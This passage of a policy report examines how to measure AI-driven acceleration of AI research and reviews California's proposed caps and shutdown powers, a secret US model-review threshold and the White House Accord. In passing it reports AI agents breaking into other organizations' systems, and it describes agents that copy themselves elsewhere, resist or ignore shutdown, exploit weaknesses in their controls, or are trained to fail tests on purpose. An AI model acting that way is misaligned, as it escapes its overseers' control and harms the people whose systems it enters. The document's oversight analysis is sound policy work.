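The result also depends on where the old trend ends and the new one begins. In the spring, Anthropic calculated the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. When it started the new trend with Claude Opus 4.5, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86. When it started with Opus 4.6, the next major model, the factor was about 4.3. Requiring a "sustained" doubling guards against estimates like the second, which relies on only a few months of data, but someone still has to specify how many months are enough.

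METR's baseline also differs slightly from the policy's. If AI was already making research 10% faster between March 2024 and October 2025, twice the pace of that period is 2.2 times the pace without AI. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher than the average over those 19 months.

Attribution is even less certain. Suppose progress rises from 10 points a year to 20, and AI accounts for six of the ten extra points. AI caused most of the acceleration, but on its own it would have raised the pace only to 16 points a year, or 1.6 times the original rate. This crosses the threshold if AI has to be the main cause of a doubling, but not if AI has to produce the doubling by itself.

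Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She quotes Anthropic as stating that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in its filing ahead of its stock market listing. Zinner reported a stronger claim, that the company had told regulators it had already met the threshold, but a direct quotation is better evidence.

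According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have little chance of settling how much AI speeds up research there. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy.

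That defense is plausible, but it applies only to publication. Anthropic could show the same evidence to a regulator required to keep it secret.

| Measure | Baseline | Who rates it | Independent check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Estimated time a skilled researcher would need | OpenAI, partly with an AI classifier | None published | None stated |
| Anthropic's automation index | Its own value in February 2026 | Anthropic's models, from internal records | Outside evaluators planned | None stated |
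| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much | Anthropic | METR, with most of the key evidence redacted | Possible delay, depending on competitors |

The consequence in the last row is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's policy doesn't require a delay if the company is in a close race with a careless competitor. A delay would matter most if progress accelerates further, as METR says it could.

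### California's proposed caps and shutdown orders

Until now, the public has depended on what companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls these disclosures "patchy" and finds the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. California may change this. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 requires companies to report an incident only if it involves deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already begun.

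The resulting report, released in November, proposes a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

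A cap needs a measurable quantity, and computing power is the easiest one to count. Anthropic already reports that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in one week of July. But an auditor would also have to decide which work counts as AI designing its successor. The governor's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". A cap based on a literal reading of that definition would restrict nothing today, since none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. A company could also avoid the cap by having an employee approve each step without looking closely. But a cap on all AI assistance would apply even to a researcher who asks a chatbot to fix a bug.

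Level 4 on Epoch AI's scale is a more practical threshold, because at that level a person supervises but no longer does most of the work. The state could limit the share of computing power that goes to such work. It would need an outside rater, a fixed list of tasks and random checks of the records, since a company near the limit would have a strong incentive to rate its projects at level 3.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests another way a cap might fail. When the company restricted work with Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed. A cap on one kind of research could likewise move the chips to another kind that is just as fast. The state would therefore have to track the pace of progress, including the test scores of unreleased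 models, as well as computing power. Mowshowitz reports that counting such models raised one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

The proposal is stronger on who should do the measuring. Independent organizations licensed by the state would test developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators could then see the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them.

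The shutdown power would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

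"Compelling" is presumably a higher standard than the "more likely than not" that Justice Stevens required of OSHA. It suits emergencies where the evidence is an event, such as an agent copying itself to outside servers or ignoring an order to stop. An estimate of research speed is unlikely to meet that standard. METR's interval would not be compelling evidence even of a doubling, and a doubling is not in itself an imminent catastrophe.

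A cap needs a lower standard of proof than a shutdown order because it is supposed to take effect before an emergency. If research is moving at twice its old pace, a year's worth of progress at the old rate will occur while a regulator spends six months confirming the speedup. The regulator could avoid this delay by shifting the burden of proof to the developer at a level set beforehand. For instance, once an outside estimate of the pace reached 1.5 times the baseline, a developer could expand AI-led research only after showing that its monitoring still caught planted sabotage at an agreed rate. The figure of 1.5 would be arbitrary, but the state could explain it as a margin for measurement error below a doubling.

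Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the Californian document acknowledges how hard it would be to disable a model already running on independent servers. The document therefore calls for outside experts to test shutdown procedures regularly, including whether a model can resist them or copy parts of itself elsewhere. Because such a test gives a clear pass or fail, it is a better basis for a rule than any current estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research.

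The recommendations are not binding, and the legislature cannot take them up before December 7. Adopting them all would still not let California inspect laboratories in China. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. Verification would be harder between the two countries than within California, because each government would have to convince the other without revealing how its companies had become faster.

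## The secret United States threshold for reviewing new AI models

California's proposed shutdown power comes with a stated standard of evidence, but the federal government forced one company to withdraw two AI models in June 2026 without any published standard. It has since set up a voluntary review of new models before release. The review depends on a secret threshold for hacking ability.

Because the threshold is secret, developers cannot plan for it and outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it consistently, though it may well have a sound rationale and a careful measurement rule.

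### What the executive order sets up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process (secret tests of AI models' skill at hacking and other cyber tasks). The agencies also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

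In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, who get early access partly so that the model can help protect critical infrastructure.

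The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. The order does not limit how long the partners may have a model before the public does. If the government used its full 30 days and then wanted the partners to have exclusive access for another 60, the public would wait 90 days without any breach of the order.

The order states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. But another clause leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the government can still block a model under a different law.

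The threshold also covers only hacking risks, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

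### The withheld framework

On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not disclose the testing metrics or when companies would start using them (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026), or who had seen the document (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

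Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the rules in a preview that largely left out open-source developers. The framework also reportedly excludes open models. If so, it doesn't cover the models that are hardest to withdraw after release, because anyone can download them.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records, totaling 60 pages, that it withheld on October 30. They include a seven-page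 "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal communications.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking. The order's wording supports this, since "classified" appears in the clause on benchmarking but not in the clause on the voluntary framework. The framework might still describe some of the secret tests. That would be a good reason to black out those passages, but the government maintains that it cannot release any part of the 60 pages.

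No part of the framework appears to be public as of early December 2026. Apart from press reports, the public knows only its title, date and length.

### Two releases under government pressure

The government had already influenced two major releases before it finished the framework.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | June 12, 2026 | June 26, 2026 |
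| Government action | A directive with 90 minutes to comply, which led to a worldwide suspension | A request to start with a small group of trusted partners |
| Grounds | Apparently the models' advanced hacking ability | OpenAI cited the government's request |
| Legal basis | Export-control law | No public order; OpenAI agreed |
| End | Mythos 5 returned first to undisclosed trusted partners; the government lifted the controls on June 30 | Axios reported on July 8 that the government had approved a broad launch |

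According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department had never before used its export-control authority to control access to an AI model. The department did not need Section 3, so the order's promise not to create a licensing requirement gave Anthropic no protection. Neither decision appears to have relied on the order's threshold, which was not due until August 1.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the suspension made the later request to OpenAI voluntary "in name only". OpenAI agreed to limit its release two weeks after the government shut down a competitor's models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access to everyone. OpenAI had an obvious reason to cooperate, though this doesn't prove that it feared the same treatment.

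The think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic had announced in April that an earlier Mythos model posed serious hacking risks. But the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the government acted because of the danger or because of the dispute. If it did act because of the danger, a published threshold would have helped it show this.

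The process may have become more orderly since then. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. The NSA has not announced whether Astra is a covered frontier model, though OpenAI has announced the model's Critical rating.

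### Five questions for the framework

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about it. The table matches her questions to the requirements for a usable threshold.

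| De Mooy's question | Related requirement | Answer in the public order |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Rationale, burden of proof | Advanced cyber capability, at an undisclosed level |
| How long can the review last, and what happens then? | Consequence, cost of compliance | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; nothing on what follows |
| Who gets early access? | Decision authority | Developers and the government choose together, with no stated criteria |
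| How can a developer contest a decision? | Burden of proof, decision authority | No appeal procedure |
| What will the public learn? | None directly, but outsiders need this to check the other answers | No duty to publish anything |

De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. For that, the government would have to publish which kinds of capability count and how strong the evidence must be. She does not ask about the baseline, although it determines whether the threshold stays fixed or rises as models and hackers' tools improve. Currently, the public would not know if the standard changed.

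De Mooy proposes a time limit on reviews, after which the developer may release the model by default. To restrict the model for longer, the government would have to cite a legal power and explain its reasons. This would put the burden of proof on the government, as the Supreme Court's benzene decision did. The limit would prevent endless delays, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model because testers ran out of time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken the opposite approach, adding safeguards when they could not rule out a dangerous capability. A compromise would be to let the government extend the review once, for a fixed period, if its tests were inconclusive.

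Early access to a powerful model is valuable in itself because it lets a bank, for example, find and repair flaws in its software sooner than its competitors. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organizations had access in August, with no published criteria for choosing them. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for access based on what an organization does. This would make it easier to notice if the government favored its political allies.

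Liu also objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI companies. However, several work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the government.

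A developer that disagrees with a decision has little recourse, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation, a way to get the restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority. Customers have even less recourse, because they may lose a service they depend on without being a party to the decision. Legion LegalTech sued the government on June 23, and the export controls ended a week later. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies rather than models, asked who outside the laboratories would even have the right to sue.

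De Mooy wants the public to receive yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, as well as prompt notice of any restriction. The statistics would show, for example, whether the government usually finishes within 30 days, without revealing how the tests work.

### Reasons to keep the tests secret

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because developers who know the questions can train a model to answer them correctly, or to fail them if they want to avoid review. Astra's perfect score on a public hacking test meant little for a similar reason.

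Cyber tests can also contain dangerous information. A realistic test might use a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed, so publishing the test would help attackers exploit that flaw. Even a general description of the tests could reveal which systems the NSA considers vulnerable and which attack methods it knows.

An exact passing score could cause trouble too, because a developer might adjust its model to score just below it (Goodhart's law again).

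But these arguments do not justify withholding everything. A driving examiner can keep the test route secret and still publish what counts as a failure. Attackers would learn little from the length of a review or the criteria for trusted partners. The UK AI Security Institute reported findings on Astra, so a government can publish some results without making its tests useless.

### A public trigger with classified tests

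De Mooy suggests a compromise based on export controls. For decades, the American government has published technical limits for encryption and computer hardware, so that companies could work out their obligations, but has kept its own assessment methods secret. For AI, the government would publish a trigger based on training compute or capabilities and use classified tests to examine the models that met it.

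Encryption is easier to regulate this way because key length is a design choice that directly affects how hard a key is to guess. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as a 40-bit key. The manufacturer knows the length before selling the product. An AI developer cannot read a model's hacking ability from a specification and may discover it only after training. Developers can know training compute in advance, and California uses it to set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but De Mooy herself regards compute as a screen rather than a definition of risk.

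Companies can adapt their products to a public limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips, which kept them within the rules. The government tightened the rules a year later. An AI developer could similarly stop training a model just below a compute limit.

The compromise is still better than complete secrecy, provided that the public trigger only determines which models take the classified tests. The tests would delay a harmless model above the trigger, and the government could reserve the right to ask to test a dangerous model below it. But developers who knew a review was coming still couldn't predict its result. To help them do so, the government would also have to describe the dangerous capability in words, as OpenAI does for its Critical level. This description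 would be less precise than a key length, but developers could test their models for the capability.

Publishing the threshold would not be enough if the government could ignore it. The June directive against Anthropic relied on export-control law, the same body of law that De Mooy cites as a model of predictability. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to define a temporary power to restrict AI models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would address the problem more directly than publishing the NSA's threshold.

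### The testing center stops publishing its assessments

The federal government used to publish some of its assessments of AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small division of the Commerce Department. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly told the center to stop days after the president signed the order. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the center had stopped publishing research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally.

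The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring it more money and influence. Critics worry that the White House could suppress findings that embarrass the industry, which would be hard to detect while the findings are secret.

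The center has still published some guidance. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a document that the center released with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency on October 16, on how to prevent and handle incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. Under the guidance, developers should expect that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. This advice is useful but does not show how any particular model performed, so it cannot replace the assessments.

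### The White House Accord

The government has also asked companies to supervise themselves. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump called the Accord morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*).

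CNA, citing a White House statement, reports that the signatories met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on a timeline. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and the companies are to announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

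These dates make part of the Accord easy to check, such as whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of December. What the controls must cover is much less clear. They are supposed to monitor "critical areas" so that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Semafor, notes that the full definition of these areas is still missing. The companies may also hire their auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to apply. That delay does little harm, but the companies will write the standards themselves, and the Accord has no published threshold at which a bad audit would stop a release.

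The administration had not explained by early November how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press. Courts could instead pressure them to comply. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Someone harmed by an AI agent could then argue that its developer had failed to take precautions the rest of the industry had accepted. That argument would be easier to make about a missing auditor than about controls for "critical areas" that nobody has fully defined.
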